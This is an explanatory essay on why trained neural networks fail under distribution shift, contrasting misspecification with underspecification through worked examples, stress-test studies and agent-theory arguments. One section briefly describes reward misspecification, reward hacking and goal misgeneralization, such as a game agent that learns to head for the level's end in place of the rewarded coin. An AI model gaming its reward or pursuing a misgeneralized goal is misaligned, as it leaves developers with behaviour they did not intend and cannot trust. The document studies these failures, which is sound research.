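# Misspecification and underspecification as explanations of neural network failures under distribution shift

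## Two ways a trained network can fail in a new setting

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. Developers train the network by running a program that adjusts the weights step by step until the network's outputs agree with a collection of examples. Trained networks often do well on new examples of the same kind but badly once the inputs change, such as when a medical image classifier is used at a hospital with different scanners.

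There are two standard explanations. The first is misspecification: no function that the network could have become is right in the new setting, so training had nothing right to find. The other is underspecification: many functions fit the training examples equally well, they behave differently elsewhere, and training returned a wrong one. (A rival to both, structural conflict, holds that the training data favour the wrong predictor outright.)

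### Training, testing and what they assume

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, introduce machine learning with an example about papayas. A newcomer to an island wants to predict from a papaya's colour and softness whether it will taste good, and has already tasted a few, which form the training set. A hypothesis, or predictor, is any rule that takes colour and softness and returns "tasty" or "not tasty". Its training error is the share of the tasted papayas it gets wrong, and its true error is the probability that it gets the next papaya wrong. The newcomer cannot compute the true error, so they pick a rule with the lowest training error, a method called empirical risk minimization. Network training approximates this method, usually with a graded measure of error, such as the squared difference between output and label. It searches for a rule by gradient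 descent, which repeatedly shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error.

Low training error is by itself little evidence that a network will do well on new examples. A rule that memorizes every papaya tasted so far and labels all others "not tasty" has a training error of zero, but in the textbook's worked case it mislabels half of all new papayas. Developers therefore keep a random part of the examples out of training and measure the error there. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that this held-out test provides a guarantee about average performance on future data from the training distribution, meaning data in which inputs and labels occur with the same probabilities as before.

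A second protection against memorizing is to limit the hypothesis class, which is the set of functions from which a learner can choose. For a neural network, this can mean every function the architecture could express under some setting of the weights, or only those that training can reach, which may be a much smaller set. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that for a finite class of N hypotheses, ln(N/δ)/ε examples are enough to make the true error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With a million hypotheses, about 1,840 examples give 99 per cent confidence that the error is at most 1 per cent.

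The proof assumes that training examples and future examples come independently from the same distribution. It also assumes realizability, meaning that the class contains a hypothesis whose true error is zero. Distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it is used on, violates the same-distribution assumption, and misspecification violates realizability. Underspecification violates neither, which is partly why it is easy to overlook. As long as the distribution doesn't change, all hypotheses that fit enough data perform about equally well, so it makes little difference which one training returns.

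*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes covariate shift, where the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same, from semantic shift, where that relation changes. A dog in a raincoat against a dark background is an example of covariate shift if every dog in training sat on grass, because the correct label is still "dog". Both examples below are covariate shifts, so neither failure can be explained by a change in the correct label for a given input.

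Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis to another that fits the data equally well. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use the term for restricting the hypothesis class. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that restriction is only one form of inductive bias, and arguably an undesirable one. A learner can also keep a very large class but favor some of its functions, for instance by adding a penalty for complicated functions to the training error. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias.

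### A class without the right function

Suppose the true function is y = x², the hypothesis class is the set of straight lines, and the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The line with the lowest mean squared error on that range is y = x − 1/6, with an error of 1/180, or about 0.006. The curve bends so little there that a line fits it well, and with real, noisy measurements a developer could easily mistake the remaining error for noise.

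In deployment, the inputs lie between 2 and 3. At x = 3, the true value is 9, but the line predicts about 2.8. The mean squared error over this range is about 17.3, roughly 3,000 times the training error.

A line can fit inputs from 2 to 3 well. The line y = 5x − 37/6 has an error of 1/180 there, the same as the first line's error on the old stretch, but its own error on the old stretch is 17.3. No line does well on both. If half the data come from each stretch, the best line is y = 3x − 7/6, with an error of 61/180, or about 0.34. While the class contains only lines, neither more data nor better-chosen data can bring the error below that figure, but adding an x² term brings it to zero.

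Recent theory states the situation in general form. *Misspecified Universal Learning* (2026) sets a hypothesis class inside a larger set of distributions that might be generating the data, so that the true one can lie in the larger set and outside the class. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, show how much turns on which side of the boundary the truth falls. If the class contains it, ordinary fitting to the training data, with no correction for the shift at all, is the best possible method up to a constant factor. If the class does not contain it, ordinary fitting loses that status, and in some cases the best method is to give more weight to the training examples that resemble deployment. (Between 0 and 1 there are no examples that resemble inputs between 2 and 3, so weighting would not rescue the straight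 line.)

Ge and colleagues add that very large models are so expressive that their class almost contains the truth. If so, misspecification should matter less as networks grow. But their main theorem also assumes that the training error has a single lowest point. The error rate it gives depends on the inverse of a matrix that measures how much information the training data give about each parameter. When many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, there is no single lowest point, and the matrix may have no inverse. The guarantee therefore does not extend to underspecified problems, which one would most expect to find in large networks.

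### Too many functions that fit

Now suppose there are two input features, x₁ and x₂, and the truth is y = x₁, but x₁ = x₂ throughout the training data. Any predictor of the form a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂ then fits both the training data and held-out data perfectly. This class of predictors contains the truth, at a = 1, but nothing in the data favours that value of a over any other.

In deployment, x₂ = −x₁, so the prediction becomes (2a − 1)·x₁ and the squared error is 4(1 − a)²·x₁². Suppose the mean of x₁² is 1. The predictor with a = 1 then has a mean squared error of 0. The predictor with a = 0, which relies on x₂ alone, has an error of 4 because its predictions have the right magnitude but the wrong sign. At a = 1/2, the two features cancel, so the prediction is always zero and the error is 1.

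The value of a that training returns depends on the starting weights. Gradient descent shifts each weight in proportion to its feature, and the features are equal in training, so both weights move by the same amount and the difference between them stays constant. A run that starts with weights 0.6 and −0.2 finishes at a = 0.9, with a deployment error of 0.04. If the starting weights are swapped, the run finishes at a = 0.1, with an error of 3.24. Both runs have zero training error and zero held-out error, so telling them apart requires a stress test, an evaluation on data chosen to show what ordinary held-out data does not. Here a single input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 would be enough. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) addresses the general problem of finding the smallest test that decides between two such candidates.

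D'Amour and colleagues treat such differences between runs as the observable sign of underspecification. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) likewise notes that in practice underspecification often appears as variation across random seeds, the numbers that fix the starting weights and other arbitrary choices.

Although variation between runs is good evidence of underspecification, a lack of variation is poor evidence against it, because training can find the same predictor every time. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent always ends at a = 1/2, the perfect predictor with the smallest sum of squared weights. The learner then makes the same error of 1 in deployment, however often its developers retrain it. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) proves that for any linear problem with fewer independent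 examples than weights, gradient descent from zero with a small enough step converges to the perfect fit with the smallest weights. For networks built from ReLU units, a common component that outputs zero for negative inputs, *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) gives only approximate results.

### Same symptoms, different remedies

In both examples, the learner has a small or zero held-out error but a large error in deployment, and it can return the same predictor every time. A developer who saw only these results could not tell whether the class lacked a good function or training had failed to select one that the class contained.

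But the remedy for one failure does not fix the other. The straight line needs a larger function class. For the two-feature learner, a larger class would only add more functions that fit the training data perfectly. It needs more informative data, and one training example in which x₁ and x₂ differ is enough to set a to 1. Without such an example, it needs a better inductive bias, such as a penalty on the weight of x₂, added by a developer who knows that x₂ is incidental.

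Enlarging the class can also turn misspecification into underspecification. Suppose the straight-line learner can now fit polynomials of order twenty, and is trained on twenty points between 0 and 1. The function x² fits perfectly, but so does x² plus any multiple of the polynomial that is zero at all twenty points, and these functions can differ by any amount between 2 and 3. For such cases, Wilson proposes a penalty that rises with the order of each term, which would keep the fit close to x². This works because the true function is simple in this example. Preferring simpler predictors does not help with the two features, because a = 1 and a = 0 each use only one feature and so are tied, even though one has no error and the other has the largest error of the three.

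The failures can also occur together. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) gives an example of a model class with two functions, neither of which is the true one. The first is slightly wrong everywhere. The second is exactly right on most inputs but badly wrong in a small region that is much more common in deployment. Suppose the first function is never off by more than 0.1, and deployment makes some inputs up to 25 times as frequent as in training. The first function's squared error in deployment is then at most 0.01. The second can have a marginally lower training error but a deployment error of almost 0.25, and ordinary fitting then picks it even with unlimited data. The class is misspecified, but most of the deployment error comes from choosing the second function over the first, so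 attributing such a failure means dividing the error into parts.

### Reward misspecification is something else

In AI safety, "misspecification" often refers to a mistake in the objective. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines reward misspecification as training on a substitute reward that ranks outputs differently from the developers' true objective. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts such substitutes into kinds. For example, the reward in a traffic-control task might include both commuting time and acceleration, as the designers want, but give them the wrong relative weights. Because the mistake is in the objective, training would steer the network away from a perfect controller even if its hypothesis class contained one.

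An agent can also go wrong when its reward is right. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a video game agent that is rewarded if and only if it collects a coin. During training, reaching the coin coincides with reaching the end of the level, and the agent learns to head for the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, which *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes from reward misspecification because it can happen even when the reward is perfectly specified. The case resembles the two-feature example, with the coin as x₁ and the end of the level as x₂. The terms can be confusing, because *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* attributes many mistakes in the objective to "under-specification", meaning instructions that leave too much out. Below, "misspecification" on its own always refers to the hypothesis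 class, and the fault in the reward is always called "reward misspecification".

### Two questions

The first question, which is empirical, is whether deep learning agents (neural networks that choose actions as well as label inputs) fail in a new setting mainly because their model class contains no better function, or because training didn't select one that it does contain. The argument from size in Ge and colleagues points to the second answer, but only if "class" means every function the architecture can express, including those that are of little use because no feasible training run would reach them.

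The other question concerns the theory of agents, much of which describes Bayesian reasoners. These spread probability over a set of possible worlds and revise it as evidence comes in. For them, realizability means that the true world has nonzero probability from the start. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that an agent that is part of its world cannot simply assume this, because an exact model of the world would have to include an exact model of the agent, as big as the agent. Research on this problem continues. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) treats the environment as a computation that also runs the agent, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) examines whether such agents can belong to their own hypothesis classes.

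Even without realizability, when the true hypothesis is not in its set, a Bayesian reasoner's total log loss (the sum of −ln of the probability it gave to each outcome) exceeds that of any hypothesis h in the set by at most ln(1/π(h)), where π(h) is the prior probability of h. For a hypothesis with a prior of one in a thousand, that is about 6.9 over the whole history, however long. *Embedded Agency* notes that the reasoner's beliefs may still oscillate forever and that it may misjudge what causes what. The theory of such reasoners applies directly to deep learning agents if they fail mostly through misspecification. If they fail mostly through underspecification, the theory leaves out the step where the networks go wrong, which is the choice among hypotheses that all fit the data.

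## The view that the true environment lies outside the hypothesis class

Some researchers in agent theory think that any hypothesis class small enough to fit inside a real agent leaves out the true environment. On this view, the same is true of a neural network, because it has a finite number of weights and runs on a finite computer. A Bayesian reasoner can still predict nearly as well as the best of its hypotheses when none of them is true.

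### An agent inside its world

*Embedded Agency*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, gives the best-known form of the argument by comparing two imaginary agents. Alexei acts on his world from outside, like someone playing a video game, and can have as much room as he needs to store a model of it. Emmy is part of her world and smaller than it, so she cannot store even one accurate, detailed model of it. If she reasons like a Bayesian anyway, all her initial hypotheses are wrong, and she can use evidence only to learn which of them predicts best.

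Realizability, the assumption that the true environment is in the hypothesis class, is harder to maintain when the environment contains other agents. *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that in machine learning one can usually assume realizability without contradiction, even if the assumption is false, but in games the assumption can contradict itself. If two players of rock-paper-scissors each try to win by simulating the other, each simulation has to contain a simulation of the simulator, and neither ever finishes. A known mathematical fix gives the players an idealized device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about what any program will do, including programs that consult the oracle. It answers at random where a definite answer would lead to a paradox. But the players then need unlimited processing power, which nothing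 in the real world has.

If the true environment is in the hypothesis class (realizability), a Bayesian agent that keeps to one policy, or rule for choosing actions, is guaranteed to eventually make predictions that match the environment. MIRI lists several problems that may arise without realizability. The agent's beliefs may oscillate forever, and it may misjudge causes. Its probabilities may be badly calibrated, so that events it gives a 70 per cent chance happen much more or much less often than that. Its estimate of even a simple statistic such as a mean can be wrong by any amount. It may also be wrong about latent variables, which are unobserved quantities such as the illness behind a set of symptoms.

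The bound on total log loss still holds, but it only covers prediction, and less is known about how well an agent can act. AIXI is an idealized agent that gives some probability to every computable environment. MIRI reports that the existing optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume realizability, and that nobody knows whether AIXI performs well without that assumption.

### Hypotheses that are too hard to compute

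Infra-Bayesianism, a framework that grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's research agenda, represents an agent's beliefs as sets of probability distributions. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, a 2025 introduction to the framework, reaches Demski and Garrabrant's conclusion through an argument about computational complexity. An agent cannot specify a hypothesis more computationally complex than the agent itself, a limit that infra-Bayesians call irreflexivity. But a world that contains the agent carries out all of the agent's computations and many others, so the agent cannot specify an exact hypothesis about that world.

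The same limit applies to an agent that modifies itself, since it would need a perfect model of itself to foresee the result exactly. Similarly, if one agent, Omega, has a perfect model of another, Bob, then Bob cannot have a perfect model of Omega, because that model would include a perfect model of Bob himself.

A very broad prior does not solve this problem. The introduction uses the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learner does well in every possible environment, to argue that an agent has to start with a hypothesis class smaller than the set of all environments. The agent's designer has to choose that class before knowing the true environment, and so cannot guarantee that the class contains it.

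### A coin that never settles

A learner that updates flawlessly can still fail if its hypothesis class is wrong, as the same introduction shows with coin flips. The learner assumes that the flips are independent and that the coin has a fixed bias, with all biases equally likely beforehand. Bayesian updating then gives Laplace's rule of succession, under which the probability of heads on the next flip, after h heads in N flips, is (h + 1)/(N + 2). If the coin does have a fixed bias, this probability converges to it.

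Now suppose the flips come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of every run, the rule gives a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome that has just been repeating, but the next run contains only the other outcome. After the first head, the rule gives heads 2/3, and two tails follow. After seven flips, five of them heads, it gives heads 6/9, or 2/3 again, and eight tails follow. After fifteen flips, ten of them tails, it gives tails 11/17, or about 0.65, and sixteen heads follow.

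More data does not help, because each run is about as long as the whole history before it. Each run therefore moves the share of heads from about 1/3 to about 2/3, or back, and the share never approaches a limit. More data also makes the learner slower to recover, since each flip moves the estimate less as the history grows. The rule favours the wrong outcome for the first five flips in the run of 16 and for the first 341 in the run of 1,024.

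The learner also becomes more certain as it sees more flips. After 1,023 flips, its posterior (its probabilities after seeing the evidence) for the coin's bias towards heads is centred on about 1/3, with a standard deviation of about 0.015. After 1,024 more flips, all heads, the posterior has moved to about 2/3, more than twenty of those standard deviations away. This is the endless oscillation in MIRI's list, and it happens even though the learner makes no arithmetic mistakes.

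The sequence is easy to predict. A learner that expected every flip to repeat the one before would be wrong only ten times in the first 2,047 flips, while Laplace's rule gives the wrong outcome the higher probability about a third of the time. Laplace's rule does worse because its class contains only fixed biases, and so has no hypothesis in which one flip depends on the last. A slightly larger class that included such hypotheses would fix this, just as a slightly larger class would fix the straight lines fitted to x².

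A different class might give bad predictions on other sequences, and the class of fixed biases gives tolerable predictions for some processes it does not contain. If heads and tails alternate, for example, Laplace's rule converges to 1/2, which misses the pattern but is the best fixed bias available and matches the long-run frequency.

### The big world hypothesis

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, have reached a similar view without the self-reference. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's big world hypothesis (2024), as quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". Javed and Sutton argue that bigger computers won't change this, because the world becomes more complex at the same time. That seems plausible, if only because the rest of the world will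 contain more of these computers too.

The hypothesis is a claim about misspecification in the strict sense. According to Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023), a summary of a talk at the Alberta institute, the agent cannot represent the best policy even with unlimited data. It also cannot represent the optimal value function, which gives the reward to expect from each situation. Javed also argued that algorithms that work well when a network has more weights than it needs can fail when the world is too big for the network.

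Whether more capacity helps a learner depends on how fast the problem's complexity grows at the same time. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) studies a decision-maker with limited memory trying to learn which of many possible states the world is in. If memory grows faster than the complexity of the problem, the best achievable loss falls to zero. If complexity grows at least as fast as memory, the decision-maker ends up ignoring almost all the states, and performance eventually gets worse despite the added memory. This last result assumes, roughly, that no tiny fraction of the states carries a substantial share of the prior probability. It might not hold in a world where a few situations account for most of what happens, and many practical tasks seem closer to that.

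Javed and Sutton assume the gap in size between agent and world, whereas Alex Lewandowski and colleagues derive it in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (NeurIPS 2025). Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which one fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. Such a grid can run any computation, so some finite patch of it can run an agent. Because the patch has finitely many internal states, there are sequences of inputs and outputs that the agent cannot produce. A larger patch extends this limit but does not remove it.

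Lewandowski and colleagues then look for a goal that would always reward extra capacity. They propose interactivity, which measures how much an agent's past helps to predict its future behaviour:

interactivity = K(future) − K(future given past)

Here K is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given sequence. An agent that does the same thing forever scores low because its future is easy to describe even without its past. An agent that behaves randomly also scores low, because its past doesn't help describe its future. The paper proves upper and lower bounds on the highest interactivity an agent can reach, and both rise with the agent's capacity.

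No program can compute K in general, so the experiment uses prediction errors instead. The agent sees only its own previous action, which is a list of 1,000 numbers. A simple linear predictor tries to predict the agent's actions. At each step, the researchers roll out ten future actions and run two copies of the predictor over them, one frozen and one that keeps learning. The agent's score is the frozen copy's squared error minus the learning copy's. To score well, the agent must keep acting in ways that the predictor does not yet predict but can learn to.

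Deep linear policy networks, whose layers only add and multiply by weights, sustained their interactivity, and their actions formed a slowly changing wave. Extra width helped them a little and extra depth helped a lot. ReLU networks, which are nonlinear and much closer to those used in practice, collapsed, and their actions showed no predictable structure.

A ReLU network of twice the width can compute everything the linear network computes, since x = max(0, x) − max(0, −x). With enough width, then, the nonlinear class contained the policies that worked, and training failed to find them or to stay with them. The result therefore does not show that real networks are too small for a big world. Lewandowski and colleagues connect the collapse with loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to go on learning. They also warn that the training method may have contributed, because it computes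 gradients through ten steps of a network up to four layers deep. This is in effect a network of up to forty layers, which can make training unstable.

The theorem that an agent does worse if it stops learning is also less surprising than it sounds, because once the predictor stops learning, the two copies are identical and the score is zero by definition, whatever the agent does. The proof that every finite agent has limits is sound, but the experiment gives little evidence that those limits make networks fail.

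### Must the truth be out of reach?

Emmy is not necessarily too small to hold a true model of the world, because a part of the world can contain a complete description of the whole if that description is short enough. The rule of the Game of Life fits in a sentence, and an agent running on the grid could store it, along with a simple starting pattern, in a tiny part of its memory. Self-reference need not cause an infinite regress either, as shown by quines, which are programs that print their own complete source code.

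MIRI concedes much of this. Depending on the definitions, an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and initial conditions but be able to work out their consequences only very roughly. Its limitation is then computation rather than memory. To update on an observation, a Bayesian needs to know what probability each hypothesis gave to it. If Emmy cannot compute what the true physics predicts for this afternoon, she will not know how much to change its probability after seeing what happens, so having it among her hypotheses does not help her.

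There is also an objection to irreflexivity, which is that learning is hard because of the size of the hypothesis class, not because any single hypothesis is hard to compute. The textbook bound for finite classes, for instance, depends on the number of hypotheses and not on how long each takes to evaluate. Suppose a learner has to find out whether someone is labelling diagrams of dots and connecting lines with the number of dots or with the size of the largest group of dots that are all connected to one another. Computing the largest group is extremely slow for big diagrams, but one diagram of five dots and no lines is enough to identify the rule, because its label is 5 under the first rule and 1 under the second. The learner can therefore identify the true rule without being able to apply it to large diagrams.

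A forum commenter on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* accepts the point but considers it mostly immaterial, because such cases are contrived. Designers use learning when they do not know much of what the agent will need to know, or when writing in what they do know would take too long. They therefore need a very broad and mostly uninformative hypothesis class. The commenter finds it extremely implausible that anyone could construct a class that is practical to specify, feasible to learn, and contains an exact description of the real universe.

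This view is plausible but unproven, and it's hard to think of a counterexample. An agent also has to use what it learns, which further supports the view. Knowing that the labels give the size of the largest connected group is of little use to an agent that must label a diagram of ten thousand dots by tomorrow.

Michael Cohen takes another approach in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post about an agent that learns by imitating a demonstrator. If the walls of the agent's computer do not break while it runs, "the actual world" and "the actual world outside the computer, given that the walls hold" are equally valid as the true model, in the formal sense that matters to a Bayesian. An agent that models only the outside does not need to model itself.

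This seems to answer the puzzle about self-models, as long as the walls hold. But the rest of the world is as big as before, and it can react to the agent. MIRI gives the example of someone who maps a road under construction while the builders read the map and build the road to prove it wrong. Every map is then inaccurate, even though the mapmaker is not part of the road.

Cohen's theorem assumes realizability, which he can defend because the imitator can be bigger than the demonstrator it models. But one commenter on the post guesses that the correct model of a human demonstrator would have a prior probability below 2^(−10¹⁴). For a hypothesis with that prior, the bound on excess log loss is about 69 trillion. A bound that large gives no protection in practice, so a hypothesis can formally be in the class and still be effectively absent. Whether the truth has nonzero prior probability may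 therefore matter less than either side supposes.

### When an inexact model is good enough

Even if no real agent has an exact model of its world, an agent need not fail at any particular task. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the big world hypothesis and argues that a small, finite set of abstract states can be enough for near-optimal decisions in an environment far too large to model exactly. The agent has to compress its histories of observations and actions into these states because infinitely many histories are possible. For example, an agent searching a building for a key has to remember whether it has found the key, and this has two possible values however many rooms the building has. On this account, an agent can generalize to larger environments because it ignores most of what is in them.

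The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh and colleagues, 2024), which *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts with the big world hypothesis, is even more optimistic. Under this hypothesis, as larger models have to solve more tasks, fewer functions solve them all, and training may converge on the function that generates reality. The argument assumes that the class contains functions good enough for every task, and its supporters are, in effect, worried that too many functions fit.

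Engineers can also make a false assumption nearly true. According to *False assumptions and leaky abstractions in machine learning and AI safety*, in most machine-learning research, researchers enforce their unrealistic assumptions well enough to reasonably treat them as true. For example, drawing training and test examples at random from one fixed dataset guarantees that they come from the same distribution. The assumption becomes dangerous when nobody enforces it any longer, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner.

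The coin sequences show that the effect of non-realizability depends on the particular hypothesis class and environment. Both the alternating flips and the doubling runs lie outside the class of fixed biases. The structure that the class leaves out averages away in the alternating flips, so the learner ends with a steady estimate of the right frequency, but it never averages away in the doubling runs, and the learner is confidently wrong at the start of every run.

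Non-realizability alone cannot explain why neural networks fail under distribution shift. An image classifier that reads scans well at one hospital and poorly at another has no exact model of the universe at either, so the lack of one cannot account for the difference. Misspecification explains the failure only if no function in the class would have read the scans well enough at both hospitals. The arguments from embeddedness and irreflexivity do not show this, because a function can read scans well without being a model of the world.

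## The view that training picks the wrong one among many good fits

A learner can fail in a new setting even if its hypothesis class contains the exact truth. The main statement of the case for underspecification is still a 2020 paper by D'Amour and colleagues. They begin with an example from epidemiology in which the model is correctly specified, then argue that underspecification is also a key reason deep networks fail in deployment.

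### An epidemic model with the right equations

The SIR model of an epidemic divides a population of N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R). Its two parameters are β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the average number of days for which they stay infectious:

dS/dt = −β(I/N)S

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D

dR/dt = I/D

D'Amour and colleagues simulate an epidemic with these equations, then fit β and D to the number of infections in its early days. The true process is therefore in the hypothesis class. But almost everyone is still susceptible at that stage, so S is close to N and the second equation reduces to dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)I. Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and the early data determine only that difference.

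Suppose the growth rate is 0.1 a day. Both β = 1.1 with D = 1 and β = 0.15 with D = 20 give that rate. Infections stop growing once S/N has fallen to 1/(βD), which happens after 9 per cent of people have caught the disease under the first pair of values and after 67 per cent under the second. In a city of a million, the equations put the peak at about 4,300 people infected at once in the first case and about 300,000 in the second. (The two curves differ slightly from the start, because S begins to fall with the first infection, but real case counts are usually too noisy to show it.)

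The paper's simulated forecasts also have peaks that differ by orders of magnitude, and the learner's forecast depends on the value of D from which gradient descent starts. Epidemiologists deal with this by using other evidence, such as how long patients carry the virus, to determine D. They can then calculate β from D and the growth rate.

Something similar happens with real data. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up the effects of many genetic variants, some of which occur together so often that one can stand in for another. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for eye pressure, using different choices of such variants. The scores were about equally accurate for new people from the mostly British training population, but their accuracy varied much more for people from elsewhere. A score's rank in the first group barely predicted its rank in the second (a correlation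 of 0.135).

The paper also analyses very wide networks with a random, untrained first layer. Two such networks with different random layers have the same held-out error, but a small input shift chosen to exploit one network roughly triples that network's error and hardly affects the other's. Deployment is unlikely to produce exactly the worst shift for a particular network, so this result shows what can happen more than what usually happens.

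### Retraining with a new seed

The near-optimal set, also known as the Rashomon set, contains all the hypotheses in a class that come within a small margin of the lowest error on the training distribution. A deep network has too many weights for anyone to write this set down, but researchers can sample from it by retraining. According to *Rashomon Capacity* (2022), Leo Breiman trained a network 100 times from different starting weights in 2001 and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. Predictive multiplicity occurs when members of the set give conflicting predictions for the same case.

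D'Amour and colleagues turn this into a protocol. They train several networks on the same data, usually changing only the random seed. They confirm that the networks have almost the same held-out accuracy, then compare them on stress tests. Some tests use data from a new source, such as an unfamiliar camera. Others compare subgroups within the ordinary test data or change an input detail that should not affect the output.

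Runs might differ on a stress test for other reasons, so they check three properties of the variation. It should be large compared with the variation in held-out accuracy. It should also be hard to predict from held-out accuracy. If the runs that did slightly better on held-out data also did better on the stress test, the margin that defines the near-optimal set would be too wide, and we could still pick out the good predictors by ordinary testing. Finally, the differences between networks should be systematic, because some networks will beat others by luck on any finite test set.

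Luck can account for much of the difference in test accuracy between training runs. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained 60,000 copies of an image classifier and split the test images into two halves. The copy that did best on one half did no better than average on the other. He then worked out how to correct the spread between runs for this luck, by subtracting the variance that would arise if each network's errors on different images were independent.

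Jordan applied the correction to 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a small classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The remaining standard deviation in accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ImageNet, 0.071 points on a second collection intended to match it, and 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same kinds of object. These results support the protocol, because even after the correction the copies are almost equally accurate on the training distribution and differ more under a shift. They also show that the raw spread on a small stress test overstates how much the networks differ.

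In a later version of their paper, D'Amour and colleagues define underspecification as a property of the full procedure for training and validating a predictor. A developer can therefore reduce it without changing the network, by adding a stress test that rejects some of the candidates. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes underspecification as a gap between what developers require of a model and what their procedure enforces.

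### What the stress tests found

For their main image experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, and 30 copies of Big Transfer (BiT), a larger one. The BiT copies all started from the same network, pretrained on 300 million images, and differed only in their fine-tuning (further training on a particular task, here ImageNet). The table gives each model's average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

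| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held out | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The corrupted images come from the ImageNet-C benchmark at its strongest setting. ObjectNet consists of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and surroundings.

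The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on corrupted ones, nor did its accuracy on one corruption reliably predict its accuracy on another, so there was no generally robust copy to pick. BiT did much better on every test, but its accuracy still varied about twenty times as much on images with altered contrast as on ordinary ones.

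The medical results are similar but rest on less data. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease did about equally well on photographs from familiar cameras. Their ability to rank diseased eyes above healthy ones varied more on a camera absent from training. Chance would rarely produce so large a difference (p = 0.007), although only 287 images came from the new camera. Two of the copies gave similarly accurate probabilities for all four familiar cameras but not for the new one. In a parallel experiment on skin conditions, accuracy for one skin type varied more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03), but the researchers call that analysis exploratory.

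In the language experiments, networks varied in how much they relied on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in training but not in the settings that matter. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The scores from all 100 networks correlated well with human judgements, at between 0.87 and 0.90.

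The stress test compares sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking", and measures how much closer a network puts each profession to one sex than to the other. Across networks, the correlation between this gap and the real share of women in the profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. In a second task, which was to work out whom a pronoun refers to, the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, while accuracy stayed between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent. Networks that relied more on gender were hardly any more accurate. Networks from the same pretraining run resembled one another, especially in the pronoun task, so some of the choice happened before fine-tuning.

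Doctors order blood tests in patterns that depend on the time of day and on how worried they are, and a network that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records can use these patterns instead of the patient's physiology. When researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests unrelated to the diagnosis, performance fell and the copies differed more from one another. A version trained without the time of day did just as well on held-out data. This result is preliminary, but it is more informative than a difference between seeds because it identifies a particular predictor that fits equally well and cannot use the time stamp. D'Amour and colleagues predict from such cases that, where underspecification is the main problem, developers should be able to rule out a bad predictor without losing held-out accuracy.

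### Does the variation fade in larger models?

Most of these networks are small by current standards, and larger language models vary little between seeds on broad measures. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs of models with 14 to 410 million parameters and found them highly consistent, apart from some outliers. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of standard tasks for three runs of a model with 3 billion parameters.

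Averages can hide differences in particular abilities, though. The same three runs differed by up to 1.6 points on a grammar test. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and the differences persisted when the training data came in the same order in every run.

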